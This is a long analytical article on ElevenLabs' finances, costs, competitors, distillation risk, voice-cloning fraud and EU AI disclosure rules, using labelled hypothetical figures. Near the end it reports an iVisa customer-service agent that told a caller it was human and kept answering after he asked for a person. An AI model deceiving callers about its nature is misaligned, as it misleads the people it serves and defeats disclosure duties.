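In September 2025 Staniszewski explained to 20VC why ElevenLabs had built its own data centres. According to Video Highlight's *ElevenLabs CEO/Co-Founder, Mati Staniszewski*, a machine-written summary of the episode, he expected owning to break even against renting within two years, because the company trains models continuously. Owning also let his researchers run experiments sooner. (The summary mistakes the company's $200 million of ARR for its valuation, so its details need some caution.)

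The argument for buying chips depends on keeping them busy. Suppose renting enough chips costs $1 million a month, while buying them costs $18 million upfront and then $250,000 a month for power and upkeep. A company that trains all the time saves $750,000 a month by owning and recovers the purchase price in two years. A company that trains half the time could rent for $500,000 a month, so owning would save it only $250,000 a month. It would need six years to break even, and by then the chips would be badly out of date.

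ElevenLabs has not said what the data centres cost or how large they are. It is also unclear whether they serve customers. If they only train new models, the savings do not improve gross margin. The company has owned hardware since its early days. The founders spent their personal savings on chips and early hires, then raised $2 million in 2022, partly to build a small data centre in Poland, which they later moved to the United States.

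Staniszewski told TechCrunch, in the interview that Wprost reported, that ElevenLabs doesn't train text models, which spares it one of the industry's largest expenses. If he was also right in Paris that model design matters more than size in audio, its training bill should be far smaller than an AI lab's. But Schmal (2026), in *Aktie erst nach 2028*, reports that companies can have ElevenLabs train models on their own customer calls, which raises costs by adding work for each client that wants it. Serving free users also takes computing, which some companies count as a direct cost and others as marketing. That choice alone can change gross margin by several percentage points.

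### Fees for other companies' models

The only public figure for what ElevenLabs pays OpenAI, Anthropic and Google is the unconfirmed "tens of millions" a year that Calacanis suggested in Paris.

The traffic figures make his guess plausible. The agents handle 15 million conversations a week, or about 2.3 billion minutes a year if we assume each lasts three minutes. Fees for outside models would come to about $23 million a year at an average of one cent a minute, and $70 million at three cents. Text chats, customers who bring their own models and agents that run on very cheap models would all lower the total.

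Customers reimburse the fees at cost, so a large bill would not necessarily hurt ElevenLabs, but the company itself bears the cost of the AI tools its staff use.

### Labellers, staff and voice actors

The contractors who label training recordings mark what a speaker said, when and how they said it, and with what emotion. ElevenLabs has hired speech coaches to identify accents precisely. TNW reported more than 1,000 contractors in July, and in September Staniszewski spoke of "thousands", in Wprost's Polish version of the interview. The company may have expanded the work over the summer, or he may have been speaking loosely. He didn't give the contractors' hours or pay. A thousand people working 20 hours a week for 50 weeks at $20 an hour would cost $20 million a year, and three thousand would cost $60 million. The hours and pay in this estimate are invented, but on those assumptions labelling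 could cost about as much as the fees to the AI labs.

Salaries are probably a larger expense. At a hypothetical $200,000 per person, including taxes and benefits, the 600 people Staniszewski mentioned in July would cost $120 million a year, and the 800 ElevenLabs reported in September would cost $160 million. The true average could easily be much higher or lower. Researchers are expensive, and Staniszewski told 20VC that only 50 to 100 people in the world are at the top level in voice. But the show notes for Sequoia Capital's *Scaling AI Rocketships*, a podcast with Staniszewski and the head of the software company Lovable, describe European engineers as "cost-effective".

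Selling to large organisations takes more people than selling subscriptions online. ElevenLabs' largest contract in September 2025 was worth about $2 million, according to Video Highlight. The company's figures suggest that large organisations added $250 million of ARR over the following year, which would have taken 125 contracts of that size. The actual number must be much higher unless contracts have grown a great deal, and someone has to negotiate each one and help the customer get started. ElevenLabs said in May that it would use new funding to build local teams for this work. By October it was on track to have 100 employees in India, according to Business Standard's *ElevenLabs targets voice AI service in 22 Indian languages, says CEO*. It has not published what it spends on sales or how long it takes to earn that money back from a new customer.

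Payments to voice actors are the easiest cost to estimate. They totaled over $10 million by early November 2025, according to a16z's *ElevenLabs CEO* (2025), and more than $22 million by the Paris interview eight months later. The difference of about $12 million is roughly 4% of the $290 million or so that ElevenLabs probably earned in between, based on its ARR. These payments are a direct cost because they rise with sales of the licensed voices, but they are small compared with revenue.

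### How voice agents change gross margin

The mix of products affects costs because a minute of narration and a minute of conversation require different work. Narration uses one model, and customers rarely mind waiting a few seconds, so ElevenLabs can schedule the work efficiently. A voice agent has to listen for the whole call, judge when the caller has finished speaking and answer almost at once. That means keeping spare capacity for busy hours and paying for a language model.

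The table compares the two. The 8-cent prices match ElevenLabs' list prices, and the other amounts are invented.

| Per minute | Narration | Agent conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the speech or call | 8¢ | 8¢ |
| Charge for an outside language model | none | 3¢ |
| Revenue | 8¢ | 11¢ |
| ElevenLabs' own computing | 2¢ | 3¢ |
| Fee to the AI lab | none | 3¢ |
| Gross profit | 6¢ | 5¢ |
| Gross margin | 75% | 45% |

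Counting the language-model charge net would raise the agent's margin to 63%, still below narration's.

Now suppose a company sells 80 minutes of narration and 20 minutes of agent conversation. Its gross margin is 67%. If agent use then grows sixteenfold, to 320 minutes, while narration stays the same, the margin falls to 50%, although no price or unit cost has changed. But gross profit rises from $5.80 to $20.80. A falling margin at ElevenLabs would therefore not be surprising, and it wouldn't show that agents were bad business.

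Price cuts reduce profit more directly. In May, the company cut the self-serve price of agent calls from 10 cents a minute to 8. In the example, that lowers gross profit per minute from 7 cents to 5, so the company has to sell 40% more minutes to earn the same gross profit. Staniszewski said in September that he would accept lower gross margins to cut customers' costs and widen use. The May price cut fits that policy, as does the tripling of weekly agent conversations between February and September, though much of that growth would presumably have happened anyway. He gave no starting or minimum margin, so it is unclear how much profit he is prepared to give up.

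ElevenLabs could recover some of the lost margin with its own technology. When a customer switches to Eleven Realtime, ElevenLabs no longer pays a fee to an AI lab. If it charged the same 11 cents and spent one extra cent on computing, it would keep 7 cents instead of 5. Customers will probably expect a share of that saving.

### Whether ElevenLabs makes a profit

The most specific profit figure comes from Forbes' *How a Tiny Polish Startup Became the Multi-Billion Dollar Voice of AI*, the video version of an article from 1 December 2025. It reports revenue of $193 million over the previous twelve months and calls the company profitable. Forbes estimated that ElevenLabs "netted $116 million", a 60% margin. TechCrunch (2025) also called ElevenLabs profitable in a podcast description nine days later, but gave no figure.

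The revenue figure from Forbes looks right. If ARR rose along the path that Staniszewski's milestones imply, it averaged about $160 million for eight of the twelve months to November 2025 and $260 million for the other four. Recognising a twelfth of ARR as revenue each month gives $193 million, which matches the Forbes figure. Such a precise match is partly luck, and Forbes may have made a similar calculation itself. Still, this is a rare published figure for revenue over a past year, and it agrees with the ARR that the company claimed.

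The profit is harder to accept. Subtracting the $116 million profit from $193 million in revenue leaves $77 million for all the company's costs. If ElevenLabs employed an average of 200 people that year at the same hypothetical $200,000 each, salaries would have cost $40 million. The remaining $37 million would have had to pay for computing, labellers, voice actors, lab fees, advertising and offices. That is possible for a company that sold mostly text-to-speech, but it leaves little for training new models.

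A 60% *gross* margin would be much more ordinary, and "netted" may loosely describe one. Or Forbes may have estimated profit before depreciation, the yearly charge that spreads the cost of equipment over its life. That measure makes a company with its own data centres look more profitable, because it leaves out most of what the hardware cost.

Whatever Forbes meant by its estimate, it was out of date by the time of the Paris remarks, because ElevenLabs had since more than doubled its staff, cut prices and expanded its agents business. At $600 million of yearly revenue, each ten percentage points of gross margin are worth $60 million, or the pay of 300 people in this example. With 600 employees, a company of that size would probably still be profitable if it had a 60% gross margin and modest training costs, but it might not be if its margin were 45% and it spent heavily on new models.

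ElevenLabs' fundraising doesn't show whether it is profitable. The February round brought the total it had raised to $781 million, according to Observer, and the September tender offer added no cash to the company. Companies raise money to expand as well as to survive losses, and ElevenLabs said in May that it would spend the funding on research, products and international growth. It hasn't disclosed how much cash it has left or how fast it is using it.

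### ARR per employee

Staniszewski told 20VC that he watches revenue per employee closely. It is an appealing way to judge ElevenLabs because the company's revenue and headcount are both public. The table uses the figures the company and its chief executive gave nearest to each date, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Date | Employees | ARR | ARR per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 250 | $200m | $800,000 |
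| May 2026 | 530 | $500m | $943,000 |
| July 2026 | 600 | $600m | $1,000,000 |
| September 2026 | 800 | $600m | $750,000 |

July's figure of $1 million in ARR per employee is partly a product of rounding. If ARR was $560 million that day, which would fit the later figures better, the figure falls to $933,000. If ARR had reached $630 million by September, that month's figure rises from $750,000 to $788,000. The drop over the summer then shrinks but doesn't disappear, because the staff grew by a third in two months.

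ARR per employee normally falls after a burst of hiring. A salesperson who joined in August had probably closed no deals by early September but already counted as a full employee. Some of the new staff may have come through acquisitions. In June, Staniszewski told Rzeczpospolita that ElevenLabs had bought one startup and was considering a second, a Polish audio company (*ElevenLabs szykuje ekspansję w Warszawie i przejmuje polski start-up*). Over the year from September 2025, staff and ARR both roughly tripled, so ARR per employee barely changed.

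The measure also leaves out the labelling contractors. Adding 1,000 of them to July's 600 employees would lower the result to $375,000 per person. That figure would be too low if many of them work part-time, but a company doing the same work with labellers on staff would look much less efficient on this measure.

### Whether small teams explain the low headcount

In Paris, Staniszewski attributed the low headcount to small teams, engineers spread across departments and the absence of product managers. He had described much the same arrangement to Sequoia Capital when revenue was just over $200 million and the company had more than 300 people in 30 teams. Engineers in the growth and operations teams automated work that would otherwise have needed more staff. Fifteen people reported directly to him, about half of them experienced managers and the rest still growing into the job.

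This could reduce the number of staff the company needs. An engineer who automates the sorting of job applications might replace several recruiters, and a team of eight can agree on a change without someone to relay decisions between departments. Doing without product managers saves less than it seems to, because somebody still has to decide what to build. At ElevenLabs, the engineers, team leaders and Staniszewski presumably spend part of their time on this.

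Other explanations fit the same numbers. Self-serve customers, who supplied nearly half of revenue in September, can sign up and pay without speaking to anyone. Forbes reported that ElevenLabs could charge up to three times as much as its large American rivals, and higher prices raise revenue per employee however the teams are organized. Long hours may matter too. The show notes for the Sequoia podcast describe a "chronically online" culture that loses both companies job candidates. When a company's sales triple in a year, they will usually grow faster than its staff for a while.

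Staniszewski's description of the structure is probably accurate, since he has been consistent about it and employees could easily contradict him. But he has offered no evidence that the structure caused the low headcount. A useful test would compare how long similar tasks took before and after an engineer joined a department, and ElevenLabs has published no such comparison.

ElevenLabs at first tried to have engineers do the selling but gave that up, as Li recounts. It has since become more conventional in other ways. In 2025, Forbes described it as a firm with no traditional titles, where Staniszewski merely acted as chief executive. In September 2026 it hired its first chief revenue officer (Dina, 2026, *ElevenLabs hires OpenAI's Ashley Kramer as its first chief revenue officer*), and then a chief financial officer.

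By ElevenLabs' account, Adyen grew from 400 to 5,000 employees and increased its revenue twentyfold while Ethan Tandowsky, ElevenLabs' new finance chief, worked there, which means Adyen's revenue per employee rose by about 60%.

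## Whether the revenue can last

In Paris, Calacanis told Staniszewski that ElevenLabs pays OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for language models while those labs increasingly want to compete in its market, according to TNW. A lab that competes with ElevenLabs has an advantage because it makes the language models that ElevenLabs has to buy.

Staniszewski made several claims in his reply that can be judged separately. He said customers can pick any language model, so they aren't tied to one supplier. He also said that in audio, a model's design matters more than its size, and that more than 1,000 contractors label recordings, which gives ElevenLabs data that rivals lack. The company builds products for particular industries, he said, and its voices and connections to other software make it hard for customers to leave.

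### The choice of language model

The claim about choice is accurate. If OpenAI raised its prices, a business with an ElevenLabs phone agent could move the agent to a Google model and keep everything else. A business that had bought its whole agent from OpenAI would find that harder. Large companies dislike depending on one supplier, so the choice of models probably wins ElevenLabs contracts.

It is less help if the labs sell complete voice agents cheaply. ElevenLabs passes on each lab's published price without markup, and the lab's own cost is lower than that price. Suppose a call costs 8 cents a minute for ElevenLabs' part and 3 cents for the lab's model, which the lab can run for 1 cent. If speech costs both companies 3 cents to produce, the lab could sell the whole call for 7 cents and keep 3. To match that price, ElevenLabs would have to halve its own charge to 4 cents, and it would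 keep 1. (Only the 8 cents is a real price.)

Staniszewski seems to expect this. In September he said that the lines between companies that make models, platforms and applications were blurring, and gave Anthropic as an example of a model maker that had become a platform, Wprost reported. ElevenLabs has been expanding too, and in February he described its path as model, then platform, then application, in Business Standard's *India may be first to see wider scale of voice AI*.

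### How its speech models rank

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a public ranking of text-to-speech models. Listeners hear two recordings of the same text without knowing which model made which, and choose the one that sounds more natural. The firm then finds the set of scores that best explains all the votes, using a standard statistical method called a Bradley-Terry model. It fixes one model's score at 1,000 and reports the others relative to it, according to Artificial Analysis' *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*. The scores use the Elo scale, familiar from chess, on which the gap between two models gives the chance that a listener prefers one of them:

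P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) ÷ 400))

At the start of August 2026, ElevenLabs' best entry on Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard*, Eleven v3, ranked tenth of 92 with a score of 1,173. Speechify's Simba 3.2 was first with 1,229. By the formula, a listener would choose Simba 58% of the time. The difference is real but small, and many customers would never notice it.

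Two months earlier, Artificial Analysis had ranked Eleven v3 third, with a score of 1,176. Its score had hardly changed by August, but seven models released between May and July had overtaken it. Rzeczpospolita's *Google rzuca wyzwanie polskiemu ElevenLabs. Nowy model AI potrafi szeptać i płakać* reported that Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS was already ahead of Eleven v3 in April. In July, Staniszewski said that ElevenLabs had beaten the AI labs at generating speech. This ranking supported his claim about OpenAI, whose highest entry in August was a 2023 model in 26th place, but contradicted it about Google.

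ElevenLabs replied with a new model at the end of September. Staniszewski and Dabkowski (2026) wrote in *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model* that Artificial Analysis ranked it first and that about 75% of listeners preferred it to competing models in blind tests. On the Elo scale, a 75% preference is a gap of 191 points, roughly the distance between first and 59th place in August, which would be an extraordinary lead over the best rivals. But the preference tests were the company's own, and its chart of the results is about expressiveness, the quality it was promoting. First place in an outside ranking is better evidence, but it may not last, because three other models had held that place since early June.

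The ranking also leaves out things that customers pay for, because comparing two samples doesn't show whether a voice stays the same through a ten-hour audiobook or answers quickly on the phone. Alibaba's Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS-Plus took first place in July but generates just 16 characters a second, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen Audio 3.0 TTS Plus tops the competition*. If a minute of speech takes about 1,000 characters, that is slightly slower than people talk. It is fast enough for narration but too slow for a live call, for which Alibaba sells a faster version with a delay of about 300 milliseconds. ElevenLabs reports a delay of about 150 milliseconds for its own fast model, v4 Turbo, and 262 to 814 milliseconds for the competitors it measured.

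Outside evidence on transcription is thinner but favourable. In May, Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-WER Streaming* (2026) introduced a test of models that transcribe speech as it arrives, scored on both accuracy and delay. It listed ElevenLabs, Cartesia and Deepgram among the companies with "Pareto optimal" models, meaning that no other model in the test was better on one measure without being worse on the other. ElevenLabs is therefore one of several leaders in transcription.

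*Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models in whole conversations inside a chat service run by the data company Scale. Users who spoke to the service occasionally got answers from two unnamed models and voted for one. In March, Google's models led for both text and spoken answers. Eleven Realtime, ElevenLabs' own set of conversational speech-to-speech models, came seven months later, so the ranking doesn't show whether ElevenLabs is ahead. Early in a conversation, models mostly lost votes because they had misheard the user, but after about ten turns they lost more because the answer itself was poor. This is a concern for ElevenLabs because the language model matters more than the voice in a long support call, and the labs are strongest in language models.

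These results suggest that Staniszewski is right about design and size. Kokoro, a model with 82 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), was 48th in August, ahead of a Google speech model released the previous December. Large language models have thousands of times as many parameters. His claim is a good reason to doubt that the labs will take the whole market. But it gives little reason to think that ElevenLabs will keep it, because if a small company with a good design can beat Google at speech, another can beat ElevenLabs, as Speechify did over the summer.

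### What rivals charge

The August ranking included each model's price, and ElevenLabs was far from the cheapest.

| Company and model | Rank | Price per million characters |
|---|---|---|
| Speechify, Simba 3.2 | 1 | $10.00 |
| Alibaba, Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS-Plus | 2 | $27.60 |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS | 3 | $18.30 |
| ElevenLabs, Eleven v3 | 10 | $100.00 |
| Fish Audio, S2.1 Pro | 14 | $15.00 |
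| Microsoft, Azure HD 2.5 | 22 | $22.00 |
| OpenAI, TTS-1 HD | 26 | $30.00 |
| ElevenLabs, Flash v2.5 | 35 | $50.00 |

By late November, ElevenLabs listed its most expressive model at $80 and its fast ones at $40. The $80 price was more than four times Google's August price, and at least one rival had probably cut its prices since then.

How much the price difference matters depends on how much speech a customer buys. A 500,000-character novel costs $40 to narrate at ElevenLabs' price and about $9 at Google's, and few authors would switch to a less familiar tool to save $31. An app that reads out 10 billion characters a year would pay $800,000 at ElevenLabs' price and $183,000 at Google's, and the difference would cover the salaries of several engineers. Cheaper competitors therefore most threaten the revenue ElevenLabs earns from developers who buy speech in bulk.

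Google's model also has many of the features that used to set ElevenLabs apart. It handles more than 70 languages and dialogue between several speakers, and a developer can make it whisper or cry with an instruction in the text. Google has put it into Google Vids, its video tool for businesses, so some potential ElevenLabs customers will find a good voice in software they already have. OpenAI has recently put more effort into conversation than narration. Its GPT-Realtime-2 costs about $192 per million characters, and listeners ranked it 43rd for reading text aloud.

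Some rivals offer open-weights models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers with no charge per character. Dina (2026), in *ElevenLabs IPO preparations could start in 2028, says its CEO*, relays Bloomberg's list of competitors, which includes Fish Audio and an open Qwen model from Alibaba. That Qwen model can't be the one that reached first place in July, because in August Artificial Analysis named Fish Audio's S2 Pro, in 20th place, the best open-weights model. It is more likely the one listed as Qwen3 TTS, in 81st place. Listeners would prefer Eleven v3 to Qwen3 TTS about four times in five, but to S2 Pro only 57% of the time.

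The French lab Mistral released Voxtral TTS, an open text-to-speech model, in March. It can copy a voice from less than five seconds of audio and is small enough to run on a phone, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Francuski gigant rzuca wyzwanie najcenniejszemu polskiemu start-upowi*. It supported nine languages at launch, while ElevenLabs' Eleven v4 supports more than 90. *Open TTS Leaderboard* (2026), an announcement from Hugging Face, where many developers publish their models, describes the pace of open text-to-speech releases as "incredible".

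### Labelled data and distillation

According to the notes to Staniszewski's interview with Sequoia Capital, labelled data is easier to defend than model design alone. That seems right, since researchers publish their designs and move between companies, while recordings can be kept private. Still, nine models overtook Eleven v3, and their developers had no access to ElevenLabs' labels. Those developers must have had good data of their own, found a way to manage without it, or learned from another company's model.

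That last method, training a model on another model's output, is called distillation. A rival could open an ElevenLabs account, send in scripts covering many emotions and accents, save the audio, and train its own model to produce similar audio from the same text. The rival would not get the contractors' labels, but the audio would reflect much of what ElevenLabs' model had learned from them.

It would also be cheap. At 8 cents a minute, 10,000 hours of speech would cost $48,000, whereas paying 1,000 contractors for a year costs millions.

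Staniszewski acknowledged in Paris that some players keep trying to do this, and said ElevenLabs has ways to slow them down. He didn't claim it could stop them, and it is hard to see how it could, because every paying customer has to receive the audio. The company could limit how much a new account generates and close accounts whose requests look like training material. In September he told TechCrunch that every customer goes through an identity check, which should make it harder for a banned company to return under another name.

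A model trained only on ElevenLabs' speech will usually approach the original without surpassing it, and ElevenLabs may have released something better by the time the copy is ready. Distillation is therefore likely to hurt ElevenLabs mainly by shortening the time it can charge a high price for each new model.

### Industry products and the cost of leaving

Scribe v3 Medical, a transcription model for healthcare, is the clearest example of a product for one industry. According to *Building the interaction layer for AI* (Murphy, 2026), it can distinguish cycloserine, which treats tuberculosis, from cyclosporine, which suppresses the immune system. Murphy, who writes for ElevenLabs, reports much greater accuracy on medical terms but gives no figure. A model tuned for financial services was still in development in November, so Staniszewski was partly describing a plan when he pointed to banking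 in July.

In Latin America the main use is debt collection. Javier Verde, who runs ElevenLabs' business there, said in La Nación's *Mati Staniszewski* that the company's best AI collectors consistently perform about 50% better than most humans. That comparison favors the AI because it sets the best agents against ordinary people, and *How Good Is AI at Twisting Arms?* found that AI did worse than humans when it compared the two directly. If Verde's figure holds for typical agents, lenders will have a strong reason to keep using voice agents, but not necessarily ElevenLabs', since Google offers them too.

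ElevenLabs has begun storing Australian customers' data in Australia, which many banks and health providers require before signing up, according to HeadTopics' *ElevenLabs co-founder says basic call centre jobs will disappear*. Requirements like this protect some of the company's business from small rivals, but not from Google or Microsoft.

Some customers can leave more easily than others. A developer who only sends text and gets back audio can switch by changing a small part of a program and checking how the new voice sounds. A company with a phone agent has to reconnect its phone lines and databases and test everything again. But the customer often does the most laborious part of such a project itself. Deutsche Telekom wrote more than 15,000 procedures for its agent, which it could presumably give to another supplier's agent.

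Voices make leaving ElevenLabs harder for some customers than for others. A customer can't take a voice licensed through ElevenLabs' marketplace to another provider, but a company that cloned its own spokesperson can make a new clone elsewhere in minutes, as long as it has the recordings and the person's permission.

ElevenLabs is trying to make it harder for customers to leave. In November it announced Memory, which will let an agent remember what a caller said in earlier calls, such as that he prefers Spanish and can talk only after 5pm. The business's customer database will remain the main record, but Memory will store details that the database has no field for, and the business might lose them if it leaves. Another planned feature, Routines, will handle tasks before and after a call. Customers didn't have either feature in July, so neither can have helped ElevenLabs keep any of the $600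 million.

Staniszewski expects the advantage in models to fade. "Models will commoditize," he said in Air Street Press' *ElevenLabs and the voice frontier*, adding that the company had to build its ecosystem before that happened. In 2025 he also predicted that within 6 to 12 months speech software would pass a voice version of the Turing test, in which people can't tell it from a human. In September 2026 he said that AI still hadn't passed, because it would have to understand a speaker's emotions and respond to them. His missed forecast is mildly good news for the revenue, because a company can charge more for a better model as long as listeners can hear room for improvement.

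### Building its own language models

ElevenLabs could depend less on the labs by replacing what they supply. In July, TNW reported that ElevenLabs was exploring its own models "as insurance". In September, Staniszewski said the company did not train text models. Both can be true, because "exploring" may mean experiments or planning.

ElevenLabs' announcements since then suggest it is taking a cheaper route than building a rival to GPT or Claude. Eleven Realtime, launched in October, produces the spoken reply itself, so the company now has a partial substitute for such models. In November, Staniszewski said that ElevenLabs would help businesses fine-tune certain open-source language models in the coming months. Fine-tuning means giving a model extra training for a particular job. A business would choose a goal, such as higher customer satisfaction, and ElevenLabs' researchers would adjust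 the model using data from the business's live conversations.

This could work well for routine calls, since a question about an order's status doesn't need the best model. Customers will probably still want a model from the labs for difficult calls. But a company that can handle the easy calls, which are the majority, without the labs is much better protected than it was in July. A fine-tuned model would also make it harder for a customer to leave if the customer couldn't take it along.

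### Voice cloning and fraud

ElevenLabs could also lose revenue if its customers or regulators stop trusting it. Its software copies voices, and criminals can use a copied voice to impersonate a relative, a company director or a bank's customer.

Staniszewski said in Paris that ElevenLabs traces its output, checks text and voices, and has built a detector that flags AI-generated speech, including speech from open-source models. Asked about unauthorised deepfakes in 2023, he said the company would "always take action", according to Fortune (2024).

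Fortune's article also describes a case that shows why checking text isn't enough. In July 2023 a political committee with ties to Ron DeSantis' presidential campaign released an attack ad in which an imitation of Donald Trump's voice read comments he had posted online. Whatever software made it, a filter that looked for fraud or threats in the script would have found nothing wrong. Catching it would have required checking whose voice it was and whether that person had agreed to its use.

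The detector may also flag more real people than fakes. Suppose a bank runs a million calls, 1% of them fake, through a detector that catches 95% of AI voices and wrongly flags 2% of real people. It will flag 9,500 fake calls and 19,800 genuine customers, so about two out of three flagged callers will be real. These error rates are invented, but any detector that searches for something rare has this problem. Detection also gets harder as developers release more open models, because each one may sound slightly different from the speech the detector was trained on.

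Calacanis's two anecdotes about voice cloning don't test any of this. In a useful test, outsiders would try to clone several hundred voices without permission, and the testers would count the successes. The testers would then run the cloned voices through the detector, including copies that had passed through a phone line. They should also count the honest users the system turned away, such as Calacanis's own staff, because stricter checks reduce sales.

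### Marking and disclosure under EU law

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, turns some of these precautions into legal duties. A company that provides software for generating audio must mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable form. A company that provides software for talking to people must design it to tell them they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. An organisation that uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial, with lighter requirements for art and satire.

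Dina reported that lawmakers gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. That date has now passed. Eleven v4 came out after the rules took effect, so the extra time may not have applied to it. ElevenLabs could argue, though, that it is a new version of an old system.

ElevenLabs can trace its own audio, which gives it a head start, but the duty also requires that people outside the company be able to detect the mark. Google, which was ready early, adds an inaudible watermark called SynthID to everything its new speech model produces, and Rzeczpospolita's report on the model suggests that corporate customers will care about that.

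ElevenLabs could bear the fines for breaking Article 50. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Forbes reported revenue of $193 million for the year to November 2025, and 3% of that is about $6 million, so the €15 million limit would apply. A fine of that size would hurt, but ElevenLabs would lose more money if a few large banks left because they didn't want a supplier in breach of the law.

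The duty to disclose may have a larger effect on revenue, because many people avoid machines when they can. In research by Twilio, which sells customer service software, 83% of Australians said they try to get around AI agents to reach a person, and they spend an average of 101 seconds trying. If one caller in five left after 30 seconds because of the disclosure, the average call would fall from three minutes to two and a half. At list price, that would cut the estimated $187 million in annual revenue from agent calls by about $31 million.

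ElevenLabs requires agents to disclose that they are AI, but the business using an agent writes its instructions, so compliance depends largely on the customer. In October, an agent run by the travel-document service iVisa told an Australian professor that it was a real person and kept answering after he had asked for a human. There is no indication that the agent used ElevenLabs' software. iVisa said both were failures and gave him a refund.

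Staniszewski expects the problem to shrink. In November he said that within three to five years people will assume they are talking to AI in business settings unless they learn otherwise. If he is right, disclosure will cost his company little. But once callers know that the voice is artificial, customers may pay less for one that could pass for human and more for quick, correct answers.

### What would change first in the figures

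These threats would affect the accounts in different ways, and some would take a long time to show up there. If a large customer decides in July to move to Google but has an annual contract that runs until the following spring, ElevenLabs' ARR will include that contract until it ends.

| Threat | Likely first sign |
|---|---|
| Cheaper text-to-speech, including open models | Lower list prices, then cancellations by developers |
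| AI labs selling complete voice agents | Slower net new ARR, as new customers choose a lab |
| Distillation | Earlier price cuts after each new model |
| Costlier outside models that ElevenLabs can't fully pass on | Thinner gross margin |
| A cloning scandal or a breach of the marking rules | Slower net new ARR, as banks and governments delay signing |
| Callers who hang up on a disclosed AI | Shorter calls and lower revenue from use |

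Outsiders can see only ElevenLabs' prices and, occasionally, its total ARR, and both have moved in the direction that competition would push them. The company has cut its prices since May, and its net new ARR fell by almost half after July if the $700 million that Stanciuc relayed from Bloomberg is right. Neither change proves that rivals are taking customers. The fall in net new ARR may come largely from rounding in the figure given in Paris, and Staniszewski has said he would accept lower margins to widen use, which could explain the price cuts.

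Usage figures help show whether a price cut has brought in enough business to make up for the lower price. ElevenLabs cut the price of agent calls by 20% in May, so customers had to use 25% more to keep revenue level. Weekly conversations tripled in the months around the cut, so it looks affordable. Price cuts were steeper in text-to-speech, where competition is fiercest, but ElevenLabs hasn't published a matching count, so outsiders can't tell whether greater use has made up for them.
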